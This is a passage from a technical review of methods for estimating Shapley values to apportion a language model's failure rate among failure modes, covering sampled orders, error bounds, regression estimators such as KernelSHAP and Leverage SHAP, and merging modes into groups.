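3. Record each change in the failure rate as the contribution of the mode just added.
4. Repeat for m orders and average each mode's contributions.

In the three-mode example, suppose the first draw is B, C, A. The failure rate rises from 10% to 20%, stays there, and then rises to 60%, so B contributes 10 points, C contributes 0 and A contributes 40. If the second draw is A, B, C, the contributions are 20 points for A, 30 for B and 0 for C. After two orders, the averages for A, B and C are 30, 20 and 0, while the true values are 32, 11 and 7.

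Each order provides a contribution for every mode. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) points out that each failure rate serves as the "after" figure for one mode and the "before" figure for the next, which halves the number of tests. An order therefore takes K tests, plus one for v(none). The contributions in every order add up to the total rise, so the estimates above add up to 50 points even though two of them are badly wrong. *New allocation rule based on graph structures* (2025) notes the same property of the contributions for a related value.

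The estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over repeated samples. Each of the K! orders is equally likely to be drawn, so a mode's expected contribution in one draw is its average contribution over all the orders, which is the definition of φ. Averaging m draws reduces the spread without changing the expected value.

Mode A's contributions in the six possible orders have a variance of 80 and a standard deviation of about 8.9 points. The standard error after m sampled orders is 8.9/√m, or 2.8 points after 10 orders and 0.9 after 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders.

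### How many orders guarantee a given accuracy

With a real model, nobody knows the standard deviation in advance. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that needs only the range of the contributions. Write failure rates as fractions and suppose that no mode ever lowers the failure rate, so that every contribution is between 0 and 1. The chance that the average over m orders misses φ_i by ε or more is then at most 2exp(−2mε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the K modes is at most K times as large. Keeping that below δ requires

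$$2K e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}\le\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m\ge\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For every share to be within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. Five modes then need ln(200)/0.005, or 1,060 orders, with five tests each:

| Modes, K | Orders | Subset tests | Subsets in the full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,060 | 5,300 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,199 | 11,990 | 1,024 |
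| 14 | 1,266 | 17,724 | 16,384 |
| 15 | 1,280 | 19,200 | 32,768 |
| 17 | 1,305 | 22,185 | 131,072 |
| 20 | 1,337 | 26,740 | 1,048,576 |

Sampling takes less computation than the full table when there are 15 or more modes. The gap then widens quickly, because 20 modes need only 26% more orders than five modes do.

(These figures treat v(S) as exact, and count a subset again each time an order passes through it.)

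The bound holds for even the worst pattern of contributions, so it usually requires far more orders than necessary. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) calls it conservative. For mode A alone, Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 orders to get within 5 points with 95% confidence. If an analyst knew that the variance was 80, Chebyshev's inequality would require 64 orders, and treating the average as normally distributed would give 13.

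Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, object to the normal approximation that Castro, Gómez and Tejada used. The approximation is exact only in the limit of infinitely many orders, and its error for a finite number is unknown without more information about the contributions. It therefore can't guarantee a level of accuracy, and 13 orders would be a small sample for relying on it. With a few hundred orders, it is probably good enough to rank failure modes, unless a mode has a large effect that appears in very few orders.

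The assumption that no mode lowers the failure rate may also be wrong, since a long problem statement, for example, might contain a useful reminder. Contributions could then lie anywhere between −1 and 1. This doubles their range and quadruples the required number of orders, which grows with the square of the range. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) uses this wider range in its bound for training data. Five modes would need 4,239 orders, and sampling would start to take less computation than the full table at 17 modes.

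A narrower range helps just as much. In the example, no mode's contributions span more than 30 points, so the bound for all three modes falls from 958 orders to 87. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) suggests running 100 orders, taking the ranges from those, and then calculating how many more to run. This is a sensible way to plan the number of orders, but it weakens the guarantee because the first 100 may not include the largest contribution. They have a 37% chance of missing a contribution that occurs in one order out of 100.

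### Sampling each subset size separately

A mode's contribution varies between orders partly because its position varies. Mode A adds 20 points when it comes first, an average of 36 when it comes second and 40 when it comes last. These differences account for about 75 of the variance of 80 in A's contribution.

Maleki and colleagues remove this part of the variance by stratified sampling. They group the subsets that lack a given mode by size, estimate the mode's average contribution for each size, and average the results. With one contribution sampled from each size, the estimate for A depends only on whether the subset of size one is B (where A contributes 40 points) or C (32 points). Its variance is 1.8, compared with 26.7 for three random orders.

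Sampling a contribution this way normally takes two tests and covers only one mode. A random order gives a contribution for every mode, using about one test for each. Reusing results avoids some of the extra tests.

The analyst must also decide how to divide the tests among sizes. Maleki and colleagues sample larger subsets more heavily because contributions may vary more in them. This has little justification for failure rates, which can't exceed 100% however many modes are present. *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* (Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that puts more samples where the contributions vary most, and reports gains of around 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case.

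### Pairing each order with its reverse

A mode that comes early in an order comes late in the reverse, so testing both tends to balance out the effect of position. In the example, each pair gives these averages:

| Orders | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and C, B, A | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| A, C, B and B, C, A | 30 | 9 | 11 |
| B, A, C and C, A, B | 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 32 | 11 | 7 |

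The estimate of A's value from one pair has a variance of 8, compared with 40 from two independently drawn orders, which take the same amount of computation. In general, the variance from a pair is σ²(1 + ρ)/2, where σ² is the variance from one order and ρ is the correlation between a mode's contributions in an order and its reverse. For A, ρ is −0.8.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that a single pair, consisting of an order and its reverse, gives the exact values when interactions involve at most two modes. The documentation of a popular software package had already stated this, but they could find no published proof. When a mode joins, it adds its separate effect plus its interactions with the modes already there. In the reverse order, the modes already there are the ones that came after it in the first order. Its two contributions together therefore include its separate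 effect twice and each of its interactions once. Their average is the separate effect plus half of each interaction, which is the Shapley value in this case.

With K failure modes, an order and its reverse pass through 2K different subsets. If 17 modes interact only in pairs, computing their Shapley values therefore takes 34 tests, compared with 154 to measure every interaction individually.

The estimates in the example aren't exact because A, B and C also have a three-way interaction of −12 points. It takes effect only when the last of the three arrives, so C gets all of it in the order A, B, C and A gets all of it in the reverse. Averaging the two orders gives A and C −6 each and B 0, when each should get −4. A and C are therefore 2 points too low and B is 4 points too high, as in the first row of the table. An analyst can detect such interactions by testing a second pair of orders. If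 the two pairs' results differ by more than measurement noise can explain, some interactions involve more than two modes.

The stronger those interactions are, the further off a single pair of orders can be. Mayer and Wüthrich constructed a game in which two players interact only with each other, while the other three have higher-order interactions among themselves. One order and its reverse gave the first two players' values exactly, but gave the other three −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34 instead of −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78. The total for each group was still correct. A single order, even without its reverse, gives the correct total for any group that doesn't interact with players outside it.

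Pairing an order with its reverse can also be useless. Suppose a model fails exactly when at least two of three modes are present. The mode in the middle of an order then gets the whole rise, and it stays in the middle when the order is reversed, so the second order repeats the first one's result and doubles the computation. A model that handles one mode but fails on any two would behave like this, so an analyst should compare the variance of paired and unpaired estimates in a pilot before using pairs.

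More elaborate methods pick a set of orders that differ from one another as much as possible. Mitchell and colleagues found that several of these beat existing methods for the same number of evaluations. Finding good orders takes extra computation, but little compared with running a large model.

### Stopping an order early

Modes added late in an order may barely change the failure rate if the model already fails most of the time. In truncated sampling, which *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) credits to Ghorbani and Zou, the analyst stops testing an order once the failure rate is close enough to v(F) and gives every remaining mode in that order a contribution of zero.

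Suppose "close enough" means within 10 points in the three-mode example. Whenever A and C come first, in either order, the rate reaches 52% and the analyst stops, so B gets 0 instead of 8. Over all six orders, B's average falls from 11 points to 8.3. Drawing more orders won't correct this, because the error is a bias. (With three modes, stopping saves nothing either, since v(F) is already known. Savings appear only when several modes remain.)

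If no mode lowers the failure rate, truncation biases any share by at most the chosen tolerance. Otherwise the bias can be larger. For example, the rate might reach v(F), drop by 30 points when a helpful mode joins, and climb back when a harmful one does. Truncation would assign zero to both modes. *Causal Agent Replay* rejects the method because it can skip a decisive step that comes late in an order. With failure modes, noise can also trigger truncation too early, because a rate measured on 20 problems has a standard error of up to 11 points and can easily come close to v(F) by chance.

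### Reusing failure rates across orders

Different orders often pass through the same subset. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, recommend storing each v(S) and reusing it. They also work out how much this saves. A given subset of size s appears in a random order with probability 1 divided by the number of subsets of that size, so the expected number of different subsets in m orders is

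$$\sum_{s=0}^{K}\binom{K}{s}\left[1-\left(1-\binom{K}{s}^{-1}\right)^{m}\right]$$

For 17 modes and 1,305 orders, this gives about 13,400 distinct subsets to test, instead of 22,185 tests without reuse. For ten modes and 1,199 orders, it gives 1,020 of the 1,024 subsets, so the analyst might as well test all 1,024. When results are reused, sampling never needs more tests than the full table.

*Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) says that storing values of v(S) for reuse "does not change the estimator at all" and is particularly important in evaluating language models, where each value takes a lot of computation. *Causal Agent Replay* instead deliberately measures v(S) again in every order. It calculates confidence intervals from the spread of contributions across orders, and warns that reusing stored values would remove the variance and give false confidence.

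Both positions are right, but they apply to different cases. Measuring v(S) again adds nothing if the value is exact. If it is noisy, reusing a stored value puts the same error into every order that uses it, and the spread between orders can't reveal that error.

In the flour problem, the mistake can understate the standard error by a factor of more than 20. With stored rates, the conditional rule contributes either 14 or 24 points in every order, and the standard error computed from the spread after 1,000 orders is 0.16 points. But if each rate comes from its own 100 problems, noise in the rates alone gives the share a standard error of 3.6 points. Drawing more orders would reduce only the 0.16-point error.

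The best solution is to reuse the results and calculate the interval by resampling, not from the spread between orders. The analyst should keep each individual answer, not just the failure rate, and recalculate the shares on random resamples of both the test problems and the orders, so that the interval covers both sources of error. Published error theory often leaves out measurement noise. For instance, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares many sampling and regression estimators but assumes that every v(S) is exact.

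### Dividing a budget between orders and repeats

A fixed number of model runs can pay for many orders with rough failure rates or for a few orders with precise ones. Suppose the analyst measures v(S) afresh each time with n runs, each on a newly drawn problem. Let V_order be the variance of a mode's true contributions between orders, and V_noise the variance that measurement adds to a contribution when n = 1. Then

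$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{1}{m}\left(V_{\text{order}}+\frac{V_{\text{noise}}}{n}\right)$$

More orders reduce both terms, while more runs per subset reduce only the noise. For a fixed product m × n, the variance is therefore lowest at n = 1. For mode A, a budget of 8,000 runs could be divided like this:

| Runs per subset, n | Orders, m | Standard error of A's share, points |
|---|---|---|
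| 1 | 2,000 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6.5 |

Twenty runs are nearly as good as one because noise is still the larger term. The loss becomes serious once n exceeds V_noise/V_order, which is about 46 here. (With only three modes, testing all eight subsets 1,000 times each would be better still, with a standard error of 1.0.)

Studies of sensitivity analysis, which divides the variance of a model's output among its uncertain inputs, reach the same conclusion. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) recommends three inner samples, one outer sample and as many orders as possible. Three inner samples are needed because each value is a variance, which can't be estimated from a single sample. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) compared 3, 9 and 18 inner samples and also chose three. In *Sensitivity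 Analysis on Interaction Effects of Policy-Augmented Bayesian Networks* (2024), the error with a budget of 30,000 was smallest when the innermost level got the smallest share.

With failure modes, however, a new order may require someone to write and check new problems. Suppose each edited text costs as much as c model runs, and the analyst runs the model n times on it. The best n is √(c × V_noise/V_order), where V_order now includes differences between problems and V_noise covers only the variation in the model's answers. If a text costs as much as ten runs and V_noise is 40 times V_order, the analyst should run the model 20 times per text. If a template produces the texts at almost no cost, one run per text is best.

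For 17 modes, the design that needs the fewest model runs would draw a random problem for each order, write it in the 18 versions that the order passes through, and run the model once on each. Every contribution is then −1, 0 or 1, so the bound for negative contributions applies and requires 5,218 orders, or 93,924 runs. The guarantee of accuracy within 5 points at 95% confidence also covers measurement noise, because the contributions already include it. The standard error of each share is at most 1.4 points. The full table with 20 separate problems per subset has about the same standard error when failure rates are near one half, but takes 2.6 million runs. Nearly all of its noise comes from the four subsets that matter most to a share, because each gets only 20 runs.

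At one cent per run, the sampled design costs $939 instead of $26,214. But it needs almost 89,000 edited texts, and checking them at one minute each would take nearly 1,500 hours.

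## Estimating the values by regression on sampled subsets

In a sampled order, each subset has to be the previous one plus one more mode. Regression drops this restriction, so the analyst can test any collection of subsets and find the K shares that best predict their failure rates. The best-known version is KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. Nobody seems to have tried it, or sampled orders, on a large set of failure modes.

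### The shares as a best fit

Suppose that each mode i adds a fixed amount x_i to the failure rate, whatever other modes are present. Real modes interact, so no choice of x fits every subset, but some choices fit better than others. KernelSHAP minimises a weighted sum of squared misses:

$$\min_{x}\sum_{0<|S|<K}w(|S|)\Big[v(S)-v(\text{none})-\sum_{i\in S}x_i\Big]^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{K-1}{\binom{K}{s}\,s\,(K-s)}$$

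The x_i must add up to v(F) − v(none). This makes the fit exact for the empty and full subsets, so the sum covers only the subsets in between. With these weights, the solution gives the exact Shapley values, however the modes interact. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) proves this result and traces it to Charnes and colleagues (1988).

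The three-mode example can be solved by hand. All six subsets have a weight of 1/3, so the weights can be ignored. A alone raises the failure rate by 20 points, so the miss for A is 20 − x_A. B and C together raise it by 10 points. The three shares must add up to 50, so the predicted effect of B and C is 50 − x_A, and the miss is 10 − (50 − x_A) = x_A − 40. The sum of the two squared misses is smallest when x_A is 30, halfway between 20 and 40.

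These two numbers are A's add-one and remove-one scores. B's scores are 10 and 8, which average 9, and C's are 10 and 0, which average 5. The averages 30, 9 and 5 add up to 44, which is 6 points short of the required 50. The squared misses grow equally fast for all three modes, so the best correction adds 2 points to each. This gives 32, 11 and 7, as before.

The fit is poor. It predicts that A alone adds 32 points when A adds 20, and its root-mean-square error over the six subsets is 6.8 points. These errors don't affect the shares when the regression includes every subset, but they do when some are left out.

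### Testing only some subsets

Suppose the analyst never tests C alone or A and B together. The remaining subsets give 30 for A and 9 for B, and C gets the rest of the 50 points, which is 11 instead of 7. If the effects had added up, leaving out these two subsets would not have changed the estimates.

(The estimates 30, 9 and 11 also appeared earlier, when an order and its reverse passed through the same subsets. The two methods agree when the analyst tests one such pair of orders, but usually not when there are several.)

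Regression makes better use of each test than sampling orders does, because each failure rate affects the estimates for all K modes instead of the contributions of only two.

KernelSHAP draws subsets with probability proportional to their weights, which favours very small and very large ones. With 17 modes, 31% of its draws contain one mode or 16, and only 7% contain eight or nine. Musco and Witter point out that this choice of probabilities is a heuristic.

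### Leverage SHAP

Their alternative, Leverage SHAP, samples subsets in proportion to their statistical leverage, a measure of how much a single observation can influence a regression. They prove that a subset of size s has a leverage of 1 divided by the number of subsets of that size. All sizes therefore have the same total leverage, so the method picks a size from 1 to K − 1 with equal probability, then a random subset of that size. With 17 modes, subsets of one or 16 modes now make up 12.5% of the draws, and so do subsets of eight or nine.

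The regression divides each subset's weight by its probability of being drawn, so that sizes drawn often don't count too much. The method also tests the complement of every subset drawn and never draws the same subset twice.

Musco and Witter prove that a number of tests on the order of K log(K/δ) + K/(εδ) is enough to bring the weighted sum of squared misses within a factor of 1 + ε of its minimum, with probability 1 − δ. This is a guarantee about the fit. For the shares, it implies

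$$\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|^2\le\varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

where φ̃ is the estimate and γ compares the misses of the best fit with the part of the failure rates that it explains. If effects simply add up, γ is zero and the estimate is exact. In the three-mode example γ is 0.38, so with ε = 0.1 the typical error could be up to 20% of the typical share. Stronger interactions would make the guarantee weaker, and Musco and Witter found that the errors of all the regression methods did grow with γ.

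The constants in the proof are too large to be useful for planning. For 17 modes, with ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, they require roughly 54,000 tests, about two-fifths of the full table. The released software also draws a fixed number of subsets of each size, which the proof doesn't strictly cover.

The measured errors are much more encouraging. Musco and Witter used models built from decision trees, for which TreeSHAP can calculate the exact Shapley values, and ran each method 100 times with ten tests per input feature. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the typical Shapley value, calculated from their squared errors:

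| Data set | Features | Tests | KernelSHAP | Optimised KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 10 | 100 | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| Correlated (artificial data) | 60 | 600 | 20% | 9% | 7% |
| Communities | 101 | 1,010 | 30% | 13% | 10% |

The optimised version also pairs each subset with its complement and avoids sampling the same subset twice. Pairing accounts for much of the improvement, since it cut the squared error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of about four or more. Avoiding repeats helped mainly when there were few features.

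These trees had a maximum depth of four, so no interaction within a tree involved more than four features, but failure modes may interact in larger groups. The comparison also used exact values of v. In a separate test with added noise, Leverage SHAP did at least as well as the other methods when the noise was low or moderate.

### Repeated draws and measurement noise

KernelSHAP often draws the same subset more than once. With 17 modes, 1,000 draws would include each one-mode subset about nine times, while a given subset of eight modes would have about a 1-in-700 chance of appearing. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, compares this to collecting coupons, where the rare ones get harder and harder to find. Aanes fixes the number of subsets of each size in advance and draws them without repeats. In simulations,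 this performed about as well as shapr, an existing R package that allows repeats.

Sampling without repeats also allows a more accurate standard error, which falls to zero once the analyst has tested every subset. Measurement noise still remains, so an analyst of failure modes would need to include it in Aanes's intervals.

Noise also weakens the case against repeats, because a second run on a new problem makes a failure rate more precise. The subsets that come up most often are also those with the largest coefficients in the Shapley formula. It therefore makes sense to spread the model runs evenly over subset sizes and allow repeats. If the additive fit is reasonably good, the standard error of a share is then approximately

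$$\mathrm{SE}(\phi_i)\approx\sigma_1\sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)}{K\,R}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{K-1}\right)}$$

Here R is the number of runs, each on a new problem, and σ₁ is the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong answer, which is at most 50 percentage points. (The formula follows from the coefficients c_i(S) given earlier. It assumes that the analyst has measured v(none) and v(F) separately and precisely.)

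For 17 modes, regression needs about 2,500 runs to reach a standard error of 2.5 points. Sampling orders with a new problem for every run would take 800 orders of 18 runs each, or 14,400 runs in total, even if a mode's true contribution were the same in every order. Regression needs fewer runs because it uses every answer to estimate every mode's share.

Interactions add little to this error. If the additive fit misses by 6.8 points, as in the three-mode example, the combined standard deviation of a single run rises from 50 points to 50.5. So for failure modes, measurement noise will often matter more than the choice of regression method, unless the analyst tests many problems per subset.

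### Better guarantees

Chen and colleagues (2025) put KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP in a single framework. According to Musco and Witter, the framework also provides the guarantee for a finite number of tests that KernelSHAP had lacked. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) reports that the framework's bound for an unbiased variant of KernelSHAP grows as K/(ε²δ), where ε is now the length of the whole vector of errors, and improves it to K log(1/δ)/ε². Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies the older bound by 50 and the new one by about two.

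The new bound has explicit constants. With 95% confidence, it guarantees a root-mean-square error of at most 5 points after about 8,700 tests for 17 modes, or about 11,000 for 50 modes. Both figures assume that the analyst first subtracts 0.5 from every failure rate, which doesn't change the shares. The proof should also cover tests of a single model run, because a right-or-wrong answer stays within the same range as a failure rate. Unlike the earlier Hoeffding bound, which covered every share, the root-mean-square guarantee allows some shares to be off by more than 5 points.

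Subtracting 0.5 is a simple case of the idea behind the Adalina algorithm. Subtracting a function whose Shapley values are all zero doesn't change the shares, but it can change how much their estimates vary. Adalina learns a suitable function to subtract while it samples. Its memory use grows only in proportion to K, which matters with many thousands of training examples but not with 50 failure modes.

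### What a surrogate does

Adalina's subtraction and KernelSHAP's regression reduce error in a similar way. Liu and colleagues show that many estimators behave almost as if they used a surrogate function h(S) to predict v(S). Their error depends on which subsets they draw and on the difference v(S) − h(S). Unbiased KernelSHAP uses h = 0, so its error depends on the failure rates themselves, whereas ordinary KernelSHAP in effect uses its additive fit, so its error depends only on how the failure rates differ from that fit. This probably explains why, as Musco and Witter recount, Covert and Lee found the unbiased version less accurate.

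The same idea underlies *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), by Witter and colleagues. The analyst chooses a surrogate, calculates its Shapley values exactly, and uses sampled subsets to correct them:

$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(h)+\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\frac{c_i(S_t)}{q(S_t)}\left[v(S_t)-h(S_t)\right]$$

Here q(S) is the probability of drawing S, and c_i(S) is its coefficient in the Shapley formula.

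In the three-mode example, a simple surrogate adds up the add-one scores, which gives shares of 20, 10 and 10. The exact corrections to these shares are 12, 1 and −3. The analyst estimates the corrections by sampling, and they are smaller when the surrogate is more accurate.

The surrogate can be complicated as long as its own Shapley values are easy to compute, as they are for an ensemble of decision trees with TreeSHAP. A poor surrogate doesn't bias the result if the analyst fits it on different tests from those used for the correction, but it can increase the variance. With few tests, a flexible surrogate can fit the noise and do worse than a simple one.

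Liu and colleagues' estimator, EASE, uses a first batch of tests to choose both a surrogate and a sampling rule, then draws new subsets for the estimate. They report a lower squared error than existing estimators for the same number of tests, but their comparison used exact values of v.

Skipping the correction saves even more tests but biases the estimates. In *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) divide carbon emissions among as many as 1,951 generators and consumers. They train a neural network to predict emissions for any subset and run KernelSHAP on its predictions, which is tens of thousands of times faster than other sampling methods. However, drawing more subsets can't remove the network's errors. An analyst could train a similar network to predict failures from a list of modes, but should use real model runs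 to correct it.

### Modelling the interactions

PolySHAP (2026) extends KernelSHAP's additive fit to a polynomial, with terms for pairs of modes and possibly larger groups. It should do well when most interactions involve few modes. The number of terms grows quickly with the size of the groups, and if there are fewer tests than terms, the fit has no unique solution.

OddSHAP (2026) leaves out half of the possible terms. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, explain that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part of v:

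$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\tfrac12\left[v(S)-v(F\setminus S)\right]$$

If we code each mode as +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent, we can write interactions as products of these numbers. Going from a subset to its complement reverses the sign of every mode. Products of two or four modes keep their sign, so they cancel in the difference between the subset and its complement, and only products of one or three modes remain. The solution by hand also used only differences between complements, such as the 10 points between A alone (30%) and B and C together (20%).

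The next table shows how many tests are enough for exact shares if no interaction involves more than two or four modes and v(S) has no noise. The odd terms take two tests each, one for a subset and one for its complement:

| Modes, K | Up to two modes, all terms | Up to two modes, odd terms | Up to four modes, all terms | Up to four modes, odd terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 20 | 386 | 260 |
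| 20 | 211 | 40 | 6,196 | 2,320 |
| 50 | 1,276 | 100 | 251,176 | 39,300 |

With 50 modes, even the odd terms are too many to estimate if large groups interact. SPEX and ProxySPEX (both 2025) assume that only a few of the possible interactions matter, and search for those few. The number of tests can then depend mainly on how many interactions matter rather than how many are possible. The assumption would fit a model that breaks down on a few specific combinations, such as a conditional rule combined with a unit conversion. It would fail for a model that gets slightly worse with every condition added, because many small interactions would contribute to the failure rate. Measurement noise of several points could also hide a small interaction.

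### Choosing the next subset from earlier results

Except for the one EASE learns, the sampling rules above treat all modes alike. An analyst who has seen that a mode has no effect could run fewer tests by no longer switching it on and off. ShaplEIG, an earlier method by Rundel and colleagues, automates this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts v(S) for untested subsets and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

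The process models the values of two subsets as more similar the fewer modes they differ on, and it estimates from the results how much each mode matters. At every step, ShaplEIG tests the subset with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the Shapley values. The calculations for an estimate can take hours or even days, not counting the tests.

ShapleyOG, the newer method, models only the odd part of v and refits the process less often. Rundel and colleagues report that it matches ShaplEIG's accuracy with up to 1,634 times less overhead. On average, it was more accurate than the best non-adaptive methods for the same total time when each test took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand tests were enough.

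Testing a subset of failure modes takes much longer than that, especially if a person has to check the edited problem, so this method looks promising. The main doubt is noise, because the basic algorithm treats v(S) as practically exact, even though the theory allows for simple random measurement error. One noisy result could make an important mode look harmless, and the algorithm might then run too few tests on it.

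### An application to claims in a model's reasoning

One of the closest applications to failure analysis concerns forecasts that depend on information the model shouldn't have. Researchers often test forecasting models on past events and tell them to use only what was known before a certain date, but the models may have been trained on later information. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split the model's stated reasons into claims, check when each claim became public, and use Shapley values to measure how much the forecast depends on each.

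Here the claims take the place of failure modes, and v(S) is a score for the model's prediction when given only the claims in S. For up to eight claims, the method tests every subset. For more, it uses Leverage SHAP with a budget of about 15 × n × log n subsets for n claims, capped at 1,200. With natural logarithms, 20 claims would take about 900 tests instead of more than a million.

In one example, the question was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla. Four of the model's seven claims (57%) came from after the cutoff date, but they carried 46% of the total weight. The most influential claim was that Musk had to pay a $20 million fine, which revealed the answer.

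The measure also gave sensible results on a large scale. The models couldn't remember the answers to questions settled after their training data ended, and on these questions leaked claims carried only 0.2% to 0.6% of the weight when the models couldn't search the web. On older questions, leaked claims carried 1.0% to 5.2% of the weight, even though the prompt told the models not to use later information.

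This is good evidence that regression on sampled subsets is practical with language models, but weaker evidence that the individual values are accurate. Zhang, Chen and Stadie write that the number of tests guarantees a close approximation to φ, but the theorem they rely on guarantees only a good fit. The error in φ also depends on γ, which could be large because claims in an argument often repeat or depend on one another.

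Their task is also easier than testing failure modes because deleting a claim doesn't change the correct answer, so nobody has to work out a new one. They also use a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness, and call the model only once per subset.

### Choosing an estimator for 10, 20 or 50 modes

The recommendations below are inferences from the formula for measurement noise and from tests on other problems, mainly explanations of models built from decision trees.

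More modes also require more precise estimates. The shares can't add up to more than 100 points, so the average share is at most 10 points with ten modes and 2 points with 50. A standard error of 2.5 points might be acceptable in the first case but would be useless in the second. The table sets the standard error at a quarter of the largest possible average share. It assumes one cent per run and one minute to check each edited text, as before:

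| Modes, K | Standard error, points | Model runs | Cost of runs | Time to check texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2,000 | $20 | 34 hours |
| 20 | 1.25 | 10,800 | $108 | 180 hours |
| 50 | 0.5 | 88,000 | $878 | 1,463 hours |

With ten modes, the analyst should probably test all 1,024 subsets at least once and use the remaining runs to retest the smallest and largest ones. The Shapley formula then gives the shares directly, with no error from untested subsets. If editing is too slow to test every subset, Leverage SHAP with a few hundred subsets is a reasonable substitute.

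For 20 modes, I would favour Leverage SHAP's even spread over subset sizes, with repeats allowed.

The analyst can then compare the errors of the additive fit with what noise alone would produce. If the errors are clearly larger, the analyst can use the same answers for a regression-adjusted estimate with decision trees or a fit with odd terms, without running the model again. ShapleyOG is worth trying if each subset is slow to test and the analyst can measure its failure rate precisely.

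With 50 modes, sparse or adaptive methods are the most promising in theory, because they can ignore most of the possible interactions. But they can't remove the measurement noise, and the average test problem would contain 25 added conditions, so it would be better to reduce the number of modes first.

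## Merging failure modes into groups

An analyst with 50 modes can merge related ones and switch each group on or off as a unit. The number of subsets to evaluate then depends only on the number of groups, so five groups need 32 subsets, however many modes they contain. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, group the input features of predictive models in the same way, and calculate that putting 50 features into five groups cuts the computation by a factor of more than 10¹³. Yang's five modes are themselves merged sets of error descriptions, so Yang had already avoided some of the computation before measuring anything.

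### How merging changes the shares

If we merge B and C into a group in the three-mode example, each problem contains both or neither. Only four failure rates now matter: 10% with no modes, 30% with A, 20% with the group and 60% with all three. A adds 20 points alone and 40 on top of the group, so it gets the average, 30. The group adds 10 points alone and 30 on top of A, so it gets 20. When B and C were separate, A got 32 points and they got 18 between them, so merging them moves 2 points from A to the group without any change in the model.

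The 2 points come from the three-way interaction of −12, which the Shapley value divides equally among its members. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the same division for input features. When the modes are separate, A, B and C each get −4. When B and C are merged, the group and A each get −6. An interaction between only A and B doesn't change A's share, because A gets half of it whether or not B is merged with C. Merging therefore changes the shares only if some interaction involves at least two of the merged modes and at least one mode outside the group.

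The simulations in *groupShapley* only partly fit this argument. In a linear model with independent features, adding interactions between pairs of features from different groups did not make the group values differ from the sums of the individual values. Jullum and colleagues report a large difference in a nonlinear model that also had independent features and only pairwise interactions. The argument above rules out a real difference there, so the one they report may be noise from estimating each average with 1,000 random draws.

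Merging can change the shares substantially when larger interactions are present. If a model fails only when all five modes are present, each mode gets 20% of the rise. Merging four of them increases the fifth mode's share to 50%.

Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to such indices, therefore warn against comparing scores from different groupings.

### Splitting a group

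Splitting has the opposite effect to merging. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, study it for training data, where a group's value might determine what its owner gets paid. They show that an owner can often collect more by dividing the data among several companies. Write ū(s) for the average value of s randomly drawn data points. Splitting a group raises its expected total if, at every size s, three more data points together add more than three times what the second of them adds:

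$$\bar u(s+3)-\bar u(s)>3\left[\bar u(s+2)-\bar u(s+1)\right]$$

For three failure modes, with average failure rates in place of ū, the left side minus the right side equals the three-way interaction. In the example, this interaction is −12, and splitting the group lowers its total from 20 points to 18. The interaction is positive when each mode independently spoils some fraction of the answers. For example, if three modes each spoil half of the answers that would otherwise be right, two of them get a total of 56.3 points as a group and 58.3 as separate modes.

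How finely an analyst divides failure modes affects their ranking. An analyst who lists reading errors as four modes and arithmetic errors as one may get a different order from an analyst who lists each as a single mode.

To prevent this, Lee and colleagues add up the Shapley values of a group's individual members. They propose an axiom called faithfulness, which requires a group's value to stay the same however the other groups are divided. They prove that only this sum satisfies both faithfulness and group versions of the usual four axioms. In the example, A keeps its 32 points whether the analyst reports B and C together or separately.

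They also tried seven ways of grouping 442 diabetes patients by sex, age and body mass index. When they treated each group as a single unit, each of the three age bands ranked first under at least one grouping. When they summed the patients' individual Shapley values instead, the youngest band always ranked first.

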